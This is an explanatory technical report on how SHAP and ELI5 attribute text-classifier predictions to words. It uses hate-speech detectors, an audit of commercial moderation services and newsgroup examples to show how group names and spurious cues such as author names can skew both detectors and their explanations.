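# Explaining text classifiers with SHAP and ELI5: what top-ranked words reveal about harmful-content detectors

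## Text classifiers and the idea of crediting a prediction to words

A text classifier is a model that takes a piece of text and returns a score or probability for each label in a set, such as "spam" or "hate speech". Developers build one by collecting texts that people have labelled and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output roughly matches those labels. When the label is hate speech, toxicity, abuse or extremism, the classifier is a harmful-content detector. Online platforms rely on these detectors because they receive far more posts than human moderators can read. A detector normally gives no reason for its score. SHAP and ELI5 are free software libraries that offer a partial explanation by crediting the score to individual words in the text.

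Sometimes a detector flags a neutral sentence that mentions a group such as Muslims, and the explanation credits the prediction to the group's name alone. Earlier research had described this mistake in other detectors, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) included it as a category of error in an audit of five commercial moderation services. Two of the auditors read a sample of wrongly flagged texts alongside their SHAP explanations and assigned codes to the errors. This category made up 27% of the codes for Microsoft's service and 6% for Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On one test set, the five words that contributed most to false alarms included "muslim" and "christians" for OpenAI's service, and "mormon" and "hindu" for Google's.

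The audit's percentages cannot show whether a highlighted word reflects what the detector learned, let alone whether the detector should have learned it. The readers used the SHAP highlights to decide which category an error belonged to, so any mistake SHAP made about a service would carry over to the category. A simpler experiment in the same audit avoids this problem by changing only one word in a sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the five services, "Being Christian is fun" 0.36 and "Being Female is fun" 0.16. All three averages are below 0.5, the usual threshold for flagging a text, but changing the group's name clearly changes the score.

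Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as discrimination against groups, so under their definition a group's name is relevant to the task. Explaining how the name can both help a detector and cause errors requires knowing roughly what the detector does with a word.

### Turning text into numbers

The oldest method is to count words. A developer fixes a vocabulary and turns each text into a list of counts, one per vocabulary word, most of them zero. People call this representation a bag of words because it ignores word order. For example, "Christians defended Muslims" and "Muslims defended Christians" produce the same list.

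Raw counts give a lot of room to words like "are" and "of". A common correction is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which shrinks the value of any word that occurs in many texts. In its basic form, the value of word *w* in text *d* is

tfidf(*w*, *d*) = tf(*w*, *d*) × ln(*N* / df(*w*))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text (often adjusted for the text's length), *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of those texts that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 posts, of which 900 contain "are" and 20 contain "Muslim". One occurrence of "are" is then worth ln(1000/900), or 0.11, and one occurrence of "Muslim" is worth ln(1000/20), or 3.91. Software packages vary the formula a little. In all of them a rare word gets a large value because it is rare, whether or not it has anything to do with the label.

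The text also has to be split into units called tokens, which need not be words. Korobov, one of ELI5's two authors, inspected a classifier in his essay *Do Androids Dream Of Electric Sheep?* and found the token "don" among its highlighted words. It came from "don't", which the standard splitter in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, had cut in two. The splitter had then dropped the "t" because it discards single letters. Developers can also count pairs of neighbouring words, so that a short phrase gets its own number, or short runs of characters, which works better on misspellings. Newer models break unfamiliar words into pieces, which then appear in explanations. The audit's lists of influential tokens for Microsoft's service include "unce", "lings" and "ists", which are hard to interpret.

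### From weights to a probability

A linear classifier has one learned number, a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each word's value by that word's weight and adds everything up:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x*'s are the word values (counts or TF-IDF), the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant, the score of an empty text. A positive weight pushes towards the label and a negative weight pushes away from it. Some linear classifiers stop there and only check whether *z* is above zero. Logistic regression, the kind most useful for explanation, goes on to squeeze *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

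*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Solving for *z* gives *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, so *z* is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

Suppose a detector has a constant of −1.0 and weights of +2.1 for "Muslim", −0.2 for "neighbours", −0.5 for "kind" and zero for "my" and "are". The sentence "My Muslim neighbours are kind" gets a score of −1.0 + 2.1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60 that the text is hateful. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag it. Without the word "Muslim", the score is −1.7 and the probability is 0.15. The word multiplies the odds of "hateful" by e²·¹, or about 8, in every text where it occurs once.

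Its effect on the probability is much less constant. If the rest of a text already scores 4.0, the probability is 0.982, and the same +2.1 raises it only to 0.998. Hartmann and colleagues saw this flattening in the commercial services, where swapping one group's name for another generally changed the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. They attributed this to the ceiling on the score. It therefore matters whether an explanation divides up log-odds or probability, because a word can look important on one scale and negligible on the other.

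Many detectors are no longer linear. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a transformer, a type of neural network. Google first trained it on a large body of general text, mainly by having it predict hidden words. A developer who wants a hate speech detector then trains it further on labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, built both such a detector and a bag-of-words logistic regression, using posts from the social network Gab. In the BERT version, each token starts as a list of numbers, and a stack of layers recomputes each list, taking the other tokens into account. A special marker at the front of the text collects the result, and a final linear step turns the marker's numbers into "hate" or "not hate".

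That last step still has weights, but they apply to the marker's numbers, so nobody can look up a weight for "Muslim". The word's contribution depends on the words around it. A hate speech detector needs this flexibility to treat a group's name differently next to "neighbours" than next to an insult, but a trained model may not use it. Kennedy and colleagues show two texts containing the word "black" that a fine-tuned BERT classified as hate speech. One is a Gab post that calls Black people backward. The other is a sentence from the *New York Times* about ethnic hatred in Africa.

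### Attributions and errors

A feature attribution gives each word or token a number for how much it contributed to a classifier's output. A local explanation is an attribution for the prediction on one text. A global term ranking lists words in order of their importance to the classifier over a whole set of texts.

In the invented linear example, the local explanation could be the terms of the sum, such as +2.1 for "Muslim" and −0.5 for "kind". For a model like BERT, software has to estimate these numbers, usually by deleting or masking words and recording how the output changes. In a real example from *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a toxicity classifier gave "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged" a 0.88 probability of being toxic, and the local explanation marked "gay" as a word that pushed the prediction towards "toxic". In the audit's global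 ranking for OpenAI's service, on the test set already mentioned, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians".

That ranking covers only false positives, which are harmless texts that the detector flags, and leaves out false negatives, which are harmful texts that it misses. The table shows the audit's results for Google's service on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, with percentages converted to counts per 1,000 texts of each kind.

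| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 hateful texts** | 645 | 355 (false negatives) |
| **1,000 harmless texts** | 391 (false positives) | 609 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 391 out of 1,000, or 39.1%. The false negative rate is 35.5%. On the same collection, Perspective would have flagged only 12 of the 1,000 harmless texts, but it would also have missed 754 of the hateful ones. A detector that flags very few texts will have a low false positive rate even if it is poor at spotting hateful ones. The auditor's choice of cutoff can also explain part of the difference between two services, since a higher cutoff removes false positives and adds false negatives.

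An overall rate can also hide what happens to one group. ToxiGen had 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and Google's service called 385 of the 400 toxic. Since only 200 were hateful, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. For these texts, the service was doing little more than detecting the subject. Attributions are meant to identify the words responsible, which the count alone cannot do.

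### SHAP and ELI5

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and treats the words of a text as the team. The auditors of the five services chose SHAP partly because it can work without access to a model's internals, which the companies do not provide. But it requires many queries, more than a million to explain only the errors on two of the audit's four datasets.

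ELI5 is a Python library whose name is short for "explain like I'm 5", an internet request for a very simple explanation. The copyright line of ELI5's *Tutorials* lists Mikhail Korobov and Konstantin Lopuhin. The *ELI5* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates the first pre-release to 15 September 2016 and version 0.1 to 24 November 2016. Korobov says the library grew out of a few lines of code that the team kept copying from project to project, which printed a linear model's weights next to the corresponding feature names.

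ELI5 has since grown into a collection of tools. For a linear classifier, it displays the model's own weights. For a model whose internals it cannot access, it can train a simple surrogate model to approximate the original's predictions on texts similar to the one being explained. "Explained with ELI5" can therefore refer to different calculations. SHAP is more uniform, since its estimators are all meant to compute the same quantity.

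### Signal and spurious cues

In this report, a genuine signal is a word whose influence on the prediction reflects what makes the text meet the label's definition. A spurious cue is a word that the model uses and that is associated with the label in the training data, but that does not make a text meet the definition.

Korobov gives an example from outside hate speech, a linear classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups by topic, including atheism and medicine. It classified 91.3% of its test messages correctly. ELI5's display of the weights showed "mathew" as a strong indicator of atheism, though the name has nothing to do with what atheism means. A man named Mathew had written some of the atheism messages, and his name appeared in their headers and signatures. When the classifier was retrained without headers, signatures and quoted text, its accuracy fell to 79.6%. That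 drop overstates how much the names had helped, because some of it came from losing useful material such as subject lines.

Group names become associated with hate in much the same way. HateXplain, one of the datasets in the audit, consists of social media posts that people labelled as hateful or not. Hartmann and colleagues found that 97% of the posts containing ordinary words for Muslims and their religion were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such posts could do well by treating the word "Muslim" as near-proof of hate. The auditors suspect that the commercial services' training data has a similar slant, at least for words like "gay", but outsiders cannot check.

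Unlike "mathew", though, these words do help detect hate. When Kennedy and colleagues removed a list of group names from the texts, their detectors raised fewer false alarms on newspaper articles but became worse at detecting hate in the Gab posts. A false alarm also doesn't prove that a word is a spurious cue. "Kill" was on the list for OpenAI's service as well. It misled the service in those particular sentences, but a threat to kill people for their religion is hate speech on any reasonable definition.

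## How ELI5 explains a text classifier

ELI5 has two main functions, which its *Overview* presents as a global and a local way of looking at a model. show_weights displays what a classifier has learned overall, and show_prediction explains the classifier's output for one text. What each calculates depends on the type of classifier.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, show_weights sorts the vocabulary by weight and prints the top of the list for each label. show_prediction prints the terms of the sum *z* for one text. Each word's contribution is its weight times its value, *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the constant *b* has its own row, labelled BIAS. An absent word has the value zero and contributes nothing, whereas SHAP measures each word's value relative to its average.

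When a detector has only two labels, show_weights always shows the weights for one of them, normally "hateful", but show_prediction reverses the signs when the model predicts the other label. The invented detector from the previous section gives "My neighbours are kind" a score of −1.7, which means "not hateful", so show_prediction would show +0.5 for "kind", although its weight is −0.5. Someone who assumes that a plus sign always means "more hateful" would read this explanation backwards. A developer can prevent the reversal by telling ELI5 which label to explain.

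### The newsgroup example

ELI5's developers show both functions at work in ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial on the same discussion-group messages that Korobov used. They took four groups, on atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine, and trained a logistic regression on plain word counts. It assigned 89.1% of 1,502 test messages to the right group. The model has a separate set of weights for each topic, covering about 35,800 words. The three largest weights for three of the topics were:

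| Atheism | Medicine | Christianity |
|---|---|---|
| mathew, +1.991 | pitt, +2.016 | rutgers, +1.193 |
| keith, +1.925 | doctor, +1.951 | church, +1.030 |
| atheism, +1.834 | information, +1.758 | christians, +1.021 |

"Keith", like "mathew", is the name of someone who posted messages. "Pitt" and "rutgers" come from the email addresses of two American universities. "Rutgers" also had the most negative weight for atheism, at −1.686, so a single address helped the model tell two religious topics apart.

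The first test message is about kidney stones, and the model gave the medicine topic a probability of 0.989. The words contributed +8.958 and the constant −5.013, for a score of 3.945. On its own, that score corresponds to a probability of 0.981. The reported 0.989 is slightly higher because scikit-learn rescales the four topics' probabilities to add up to 1.

None of ELI5's top seven words for medicine occurs in this message. All of the +8.958 came from lower-ranked words, which the highlighting showed included parts of email addresses. This is normal when the vocabulary is large. For a similar selection of messages, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* gives a vocabulary of 34,118 words, of which an average message contains 159. A list of top weights can therefore show that a model has learned something odd without explaining any particular prediction.

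The developers removed headers and signatures from all the messages and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 85.2%, which they argue is the fairer figure. In the original data, a model could classify some messages correctly by recognising an author or address it had seen in training, which doesn't help with messages from new senders. The developers found this problem by looking at the weights, and would have kept the headers if they had gone by accuracy alone. They add that a better test, with related messages kept together in either the training set or the test set, would also have exposed it.

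The scikit-learn example provides good evidence that headers inflate the score. It uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and reports an F-score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. Removing headers, signatures and quoted text from only the test messages lowered the F-score from 0.88 to 0.77. The evidence is weaker for the tutorial's suggestion that the retrained model is probably better on unseen messages. Stripping the training messages as well did not improve the scikit-learn classifier's F-score on the stripped test messages, which stayed at 0.77.

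The cleaning also removed the last paragraph of the kidney-stone message, where the painkiller Demerol is mentioned, apparently because the filter treated that paragraph as part of the signature.

Dropping very common words such as "do" and "my" brought the accuracy back up to 87.1%. Switching from counts to TF-IDF gave 89.2%, and doing both gave 89.3%, slightly more than the original model had scored with the headers. The developers then tried a faster linear classifier on words and word pairs, which reached 89.9%. In its weight table, "rutgers" ranked fourth for Christianity.

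The cleaning had not removed the lines that introduce quoted messages, so the address remained in them. The model that scored 89.3% was trained on the same messages, so the address probably helped it too. Korobov also removed the quotes and then scored at most 82.0%, even after dropping common words and fragments such as "don".

### Reading a table of weights

The later table also shows how a ranking can understate a cue. One address, athos.rutgers.edu, supplied at least four entries for Christianity: "rutgers" (+2.977), "rutgers edu" (+2.963), "athos" (+1.901) and "athos rutgers" (+1.901). Each ranks below "church" (+3.245), but a message that contains the address gets all four, for a combined weight of 9.742, three times that of "church".

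ELI5's tables of linear weights come with a warning that when features depend on one another, their weights do not show their importance. How weight is divided among related words depends on how the model was trained. Korobov compares two common ways of penalising large weights. Ridge regression tends to keep all the related words and give each a smaller weight, so an important group of words can be missing from the top of the list. Lasso may keep one word and set another's weight to zero, even if the other is almost as informative.

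Another ELI5 warning is about scale. With TF-IDF, the word with the largest weight does not necessarily have the most influence. In the earlier example, "are" would need a weight more than 35 times that of "Muslim" to contribute as much. ELI5's show_prediction gives a better idea of a word's influence because it includes the word's TF-IDF value.

ELI5 also includes a warning that rare words can have large weights. Such a word may decide how the few texts containing it are classified and have no effect on the rest.

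### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a text through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the text contains a certain word. Each point in the tree has a value. In a simple tree classifier, this is the share of training texts at that point that have the label. According to ELI5's *scikit-learn* page, show_prediction follows the text's path down the tree and credits each change in value to the word in the question. The value at the top, before any question, becomes the constant.

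The credit ELI5 gives each word can depend on the order of the splits in a decision tree. For example, a training set might have equal numbers of posts containing both "Muslims" and "vermin", only "Muslims", only "vermin", and neither. Only the posts with both words are hateful, so the value at the top of the tree is 0.25. If the tree splits on "Muslims" first, the value for a post with both words rises to 0.5, and then to 1 after the split on "vermin". ELI5 therefore credits "Muslims" with +0.25 and "vermin" with +0.5. A tree that splits on "vermin" first makes the same prediction for every post, but ELI5 credits "vermin" with +0.25 and "Muslims" with +0.5.

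Words that are not in the text can also receive credit. For a post that contains "Muslims" but not "vermin", the prediction moves from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0, so "vermin" gets −0.5 for being absent. ELI5 has a filter that hides absent features, but the remaining credits then no longer add up to the prediction.

Developers usually combine many trees. In a random forest, the prediction is the average over all the trees, and ELI5 averages the credits in the same way. The global view of a forest is less informative than that of a linear model because its importance scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, have no sign. A word that marks harmless posts can therefore rank as high as one that marks hateful posts.

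### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works for any classifier, provided that the developer has labelled texts. The software measures the classifier's accuracy, shuffles one word's values among the texts and measures accuracy again. If the model relied on the word, accuracy falls. scikit-learn defines the importance of word *j* as

*I*ⱼ = *s* − (1/*K*) Σₖ *s*ⱼₖ

where *s* is the original accuracy, *K* is the number of shuffles and *s*ⱼₖ is the accuracy after shuffle *k*.

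ELI5's *Permutation Importance* explains that the method shuffles values instead of deleting them because a trained model expects a value for every feature. A developer who removed a word completely would have to retrain the model, and the result would show what may matter in the dataset rather than what matters to the original model.

The method suits data with a few dozen columns better than text. ELI5 shuffles each feature five times by default. For the newsgroup classifier's 35,800 words, that would take about 179,000 passes through the 1,502 test messages, or some 269 million predictions.

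The developer would learn very little from most of that work. If a word occurs in three messages, shuffling removes it from at most those three and adds it to at most three others. Even if all six predictions went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

The method can also underestimate the importance of related words. When the software shuffles "rutgers", the classifier can still identify the address from "athos", so both words can score low even if the address matters a great deal. But "Mathew" could well score high, since the name also helps with the test messages. The method measures how useful a word is on the data at hand, whether or not the word is related to the topic.

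### TextExplainer

For classifiers without readable word weights, such as a fine-tuned BERT or a commercial moderation service, ELI5 provides TextExplainer. This is its version of LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME relies on the idea that a simple model can often imitate a complex one on texts similar to a given text, even if it cannot do so for all texts.

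The developers demonstrate this in ELI5's *TextExplainer*, using a newsgroup classifier that ELI5 cannot read directly. The classifier condenses each message into 100 numbers, which it passes to a non-linear model. It gave the kidney-stone message a 0.995 probability of being about medicine. TextExplainer works as follows:

1. It makes 5,000 distorted copies of the message by deleting random words. Some copies lose a single word and others lose nearly all of them.
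2. It runs the black box, here the newsgroup classifier, on every copy and records the probabilities.
3. It trains a surrogate, by default a logistic regression on words and pairs of neighbouring words, to reproduce those probabilities. The true topic of the message plays no part in this. Copies that are closer to the original count for more.
4. It displays the surrogate's contributions, just as ELI5 would for any other linear classifier.
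5. It compares the surrogate with the black box on copies that it held back from training. In the source code of ELI5, these make up 30% of the total.

For closeness, TextExplainer uses cosine similarity. If a text has *n* words and a copy has lost *k* of them, the copy counts with a weight of

√(1 − *k*/*n*)

A copy that has lost half its words still gets a weight of 0.71, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.32. "Close to the original" is therefore a loose description, since heavily altered copies still strongly influence the result. ELI5 has a setting that concentrates on the closest copies. This choice matters because, according to ELI5's *LIME*, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

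The comparison in step 5 produces two scores, both weighted by closeness. Accuracy is the share of held-back copies for which the surrogate and the black box choose the same label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares their probabilities. For one copy it is

KL = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the black box's probability for label *k* and *q*ₖ is the surrogate's. It is zero when they agree perfectly. If the black box is certain of a label and the surrogate gives that label only 0.72, the divergence is 0.33.

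For the kidney-stone message, accuracy was 0.986 and the divergence was 0.020, both good scores. The developers also checked the explanation by deleting six words, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain". The predicted probability of medicine dropped from 0.995 to 0.376, so these words did affect the classifier's prediction.

A surrogate with good scores can still be wrong about some changes to the text. The developers replaced the logistic regression with a very small decision tree, which scored 0.984 and 0.038. The tree predicted a probability of about 0.65 for medicine without "kidney" and "pain". When the developers deleted only those words from the message, the black box still gave medicine 0.894, probably because the tree's figure is an average over copies that had lost many other words too.

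### When TextExplainer fails

The same tutorial includes two deliberate failures. In one, the developers wrote an artificial classifier that labels a text "medicine" if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and "atheism" otherwise. TextExplainer correctly highlighted "medication" but missed the length rule because its surrogate uses only words and word pairs as features. When the developers added a feature for odd or even length, both scores became very good. In practice, a developer would have to suspect the length rule before adding such a feature.

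In the other, they used a real classifier that reads runs of four or five characters instead of whole words. It is linear, so ELI5 can also show its actual contributions for comparison. TextExplainer gave a plausible explanation in terms of whole words, which is not how the classifier works. The copies had only ever lost whole words, so nothing in them could show that the classifier was responding to parts of words. The developers then had TextExplainer delete single characters, with these results:

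| Classifier | How TextExplainer explained it | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Default settings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Length rule | Odd/even feature added | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Character runs | Whole words deleted | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Character runs | Characters deleted, 5,000 copies | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Character runs | Characters deleted, 50,000 copies | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Character runs | At most three characters deleted | 1.00 | 0.71 |

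The explanation of the length rule has poor scores, so a reader can tell that it failed. But the misleading whole-word explanation of the character-based classifier scores better than either of the first two character-level explanations. Even so, the noisy character-level explanation made with 5,000 copies showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered, which the whole-word version could not show. With 50,000 copies, explaining this one message took longer than training the classifier.

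The last row shows why both scores are worth checking. With so few characters missing, the classifier still labeled nearly all the copies as medicine, so the surrogate could pick the right label almost every time without learning much, but its probabilities were far off. Something similar could happen with a post that a hate speech detector keeps flagging whatever TextExplainer deletes.

These failures are relevant to real detectors, because a classifier that uses runs of characters to catch misspelled insults is the kind that the default settings misrepresent. The default surrogate can also misrepresent transformers, which read each word in context, because it adds up separate effects for words and neighbouring pairs. If a group's name matters only in combination with an insult five words away, the surrogate can't represent that combination and splits its effect between the two words.

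TextExplainer also needs 5,000 queries for each text, so explaining 1,000 posts through a commercial service would take five million queries. Its contributions are not directly comparable with those from the original LIME library, because ELI5 trains a classifier as its default surrogate and gives contributions in log-odds, while the original library fits a regression to the probabilities.

### Current release and supported models

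PyPI lists ELI5 0.16.0 as the current release, dated 20 April 2024. The year should almost certainly be 2025, since the previous version, 0.15.0, is dated 6 April 2025. ELI5 now requires Python 3.9 and scikit-learn 1.6 or later.

ELI5 can explain individual predictions for scikit-learn's linear classifiers, decision trees and most of its tree ensembles, and for XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for combining trees. For CatBoost, a third such library, it offers only global importance scores. It can explain support vector machines only if they are linear. It can also highlight words in the text itself, but not if the developer has replaced scikit-learn's standard tokenizer.

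The list has no direct support for text transformers such as BERT, so TextExplainer is the way to get a local explanation for them. Version 0.15.0 added support for OpenAI's language models, but this feature colours the words of the model's answer by the probability the model gave them, with green for likely words and red for unlikely ones, as ELI5's *OpenAI* explains. If a moderator asks such a model whether a post is hateful and the answer is a bright green "yes", the colour indicates that the model gave that word a high probability. It doesn't show which words in the post led to the answer.

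## How SHAP divides a prediction among words

In a decision tree, the credit ELI5 gives a word can depend on which word the tree tests first. SHAP removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. It uses a rule for dividing a team's winnings that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s. Each member gets the average amount by which the winnings rise when that member joins, across all the orders in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the words are the team and the classifier's output is the winnings.

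### The Shapley value of a word

Suppose an invented detector gives an empty text a score of 0.05, "hate" alone 0.55, "women" alone 0.15 and "hate women" 0.95. The two words can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Added by "hate" | Added by "women" |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" first | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "women" first | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.90, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty text. In SHAP, the empty text's score, here 0.05, is called the base value.

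For a text of *n* words, the SHAP value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other words, including the empty one. |*S*| is the number of words in the subset, and *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only those words are present. *S* ∪ {*i*} is the same subset with word *i* added, so the second bracket is the resulting change in output. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The *n* words can be added in *n*! orders, and the first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. With two words, every share is one half, so the formula gives the plain averages in the table.

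"Hate" alone raises the invented detector's score by 0.50, and "women" alone raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.90, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this extra 0.30 equally between the two words, so "women" gets 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.

A second invented detector could give "hate" alone 0.70 and "women" alone 0.30, with the same scores as before for the empty and the full text. It has no bonus for the combination, but its SHAP values are again 0.65 and 0.25, so the SHAP values for this one text don't distinguish the two detectors. Yet the second detector adds 0.25 for "women" even when "hate" is absent, which is much more worrying. Some software can also estimate the bonuses for pairs of words. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* demonstrates this with a Python library for Shapley values. For the first detector, the estimates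 would be 0.50 for "hate", 0.10 for "women" and 0.30 for the pair.

The values also depend on the scale of the output. In log-odds, the first detector's four scores give "hate" 3.91 and "women" 1.98, so the share of "women" rises from 28% to 34%. SHAP values add up on either scale. In the first example of SHAP's tutorial on film reviews, the probability that a review is positive goes from a base value of 0.437 to 0.924, and the values in probability units add up to the difference of 0.487. The tutorial, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, recommends log-odds on the grounds that probabilities are not additive. A better reason is that probabilities near 0 and 1 change little even when the log-odds change a lot.

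### Why this formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the base value. LIME (the method behind ELI5's TextExplainer) and five other methods produce explanations of this form but choose the φ's differently. Lundberg and Lee looked for a choice with three properties.

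Local accuracy requires the base value and the word values to add up to the classifier's output for the text. Missingness requires a word missing from the input to have a value of zero. Consistency requires that if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other words are present, the word's value does not fall.

ELI5's method for decision trees lacks consistency, according to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), which calls it the Saabas method. For instance, in the earlier example, ELI5 divides credit between "Muslims" and "vermin" differently in two trees that make identical predictions. Shapley values give each word 0.375 in both trees.

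Shapley values are the only ones that have all three properties and also satisfy symmetry, which requires that two words with identical effects get identical values. Lundberg and Lee's theorem omits symmetry, which they consider redundant, but the three properties alone allow other values. For example, an explainer that always adds the words in alphabetical order has all three, yet it gives "hate" 0.50 and "women" 0.40 in the invented example, which differ from the Shapley values. With symmetry included, the result rests on a 1985 proof by Peyton Young.

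Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the Shapley split matches people's intuitions. In one story, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In another story, three men earn $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man got four right and the third none, so the Shapley shares are $3, $2 and $0. Answers from 30 people on the first story and 52 on the second agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. This is some evidence that the split seems fair to people who know how the score works. It is weaker evidence that people can read SHAP values correctly, since someone who sees 0.65 and 0.25 next to two words does not know the four scores behind them.

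The theorem also takes *v* as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes defining *v* as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation. Two explainers can satisfy every property and still produce different attributions because they define a word's absence differently.

### What an absent word means

A classifier can only score a complete text, so the explainer has to fill or close the gaps left by absent words. It can delete the words, as TextExplainer does, or replace them with a placeholder, such as the mask token that marks hidden words in BERT's original training. It can also fill the gaps with material from other texts, called background texts, and average the classifier's outputs.

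For transformers, SHAP replaces absent tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none. A setting determines whether several absent tokens in a row share one placeholder or get one each. SHAP makes only one masked text for each subset, so it does not average over different masked versions of the same subset.

The film-review tutorial includes a direct comparison of two kinds of placeholder. Its classifier, a smaller relative of BERT, gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". Replacing "like" and "this" with two mask tokens lowers the log-odds by 4.56, to 0.60. Replacing the same two words with a single "..." lowers them by only 0.94, to 4.22. Part of this almost fivefold difference may come from the effect of the placeholders themselves, which are unusual in film reviews.

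When placeholders replace masked words, the base value is the output for a completely masked text. In SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an emotion classifier's log-odds for "sadness" are −1.84 for such a text and 5.63 for "i didnt feel humiliated". The SHAP values for the four words, in order, are −0.20, −0.09, +1.22 and +6.54. "Humiliated" accounts for most of the rise, while "didnt" made almost no difference on average, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

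Base values can also differ between texts. In the film-review tutorial they are 0.437 for one review and 0.461 for another, probably because the longer review contains more mask tokens when fully masked. The values in the two explanations are therefore relative to slightly different starting points.

Background texts change the comparison more fundamentally. Suppose the background for the invented detector consists of posts about other groups, such as "thank teachers" and "visit Muslims". When "women" is absent, SHAP now replaces it with another group, as in "hate teachers" and "hate Muslims". If these texts score 0.90 on average, "hate" alone scores 0.90 instead of 0.55. If the average is 0.15 whenever "hate" is absent, with or without "women", then "hate" gets (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775 and "women" gets (0.00 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.025.

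For the same detector, SHAP gives "women" a value of 0.25 compared with no word at all, and 0.025 compared with the name of another group. The comparison with another group's name helps check whether the detector singles out women, but it would hide a reaction to any group's name. Checking for that reaction requires the comparison with no word.

### Interventional and conditional values

An explainer that uses background texts also has to decide which of them may fill a gap. The interventional approach uses all of them, whether or not they fit the words that are present. The conditional approach, which some researchers call observational, uses only texts that share those words. In symbols,

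interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) ]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ]

where *f* is the classifier, *x*ₛ is the part of the text that is present, *X* is a random background text, *X*ᵣ is the part of it that fills the gaps, and E means the average. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average. They then compute them by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if that assumption holds, and the words of a text are never independent.

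The difference matters in the following invented case. Half the posts in a collection mention Muslims. "Vermin" occurs in 60% of those posts and in 20% of the others. A detector ignores the word "Muslims" and scores a post 1 if it contains "vermin" and 0 if it does not, so its average score is 0.4. A harmless post that mentions Muslims but does not contain "vermin" scores 0.

| | "Muslims" (present) | "vermin" (absent) | Sum |
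|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Conditional | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The conditional method credits "Muslims" because the word carries information about the rest of the post. When "Muslims" is considered first, knowing only that the post contains it raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.6. When it is considered second, the absence of "vermin" already determines the score, so "Muslims" adds nothing. The average of the two contributions is +0.1. Someone reading the conditional explanation could easily conclude that the detector is biased against mentions of Muslims, even though it does not use the word.

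In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on health survey records from 25,535 people to predict whether each person would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values did because it is correlated with features the model used.

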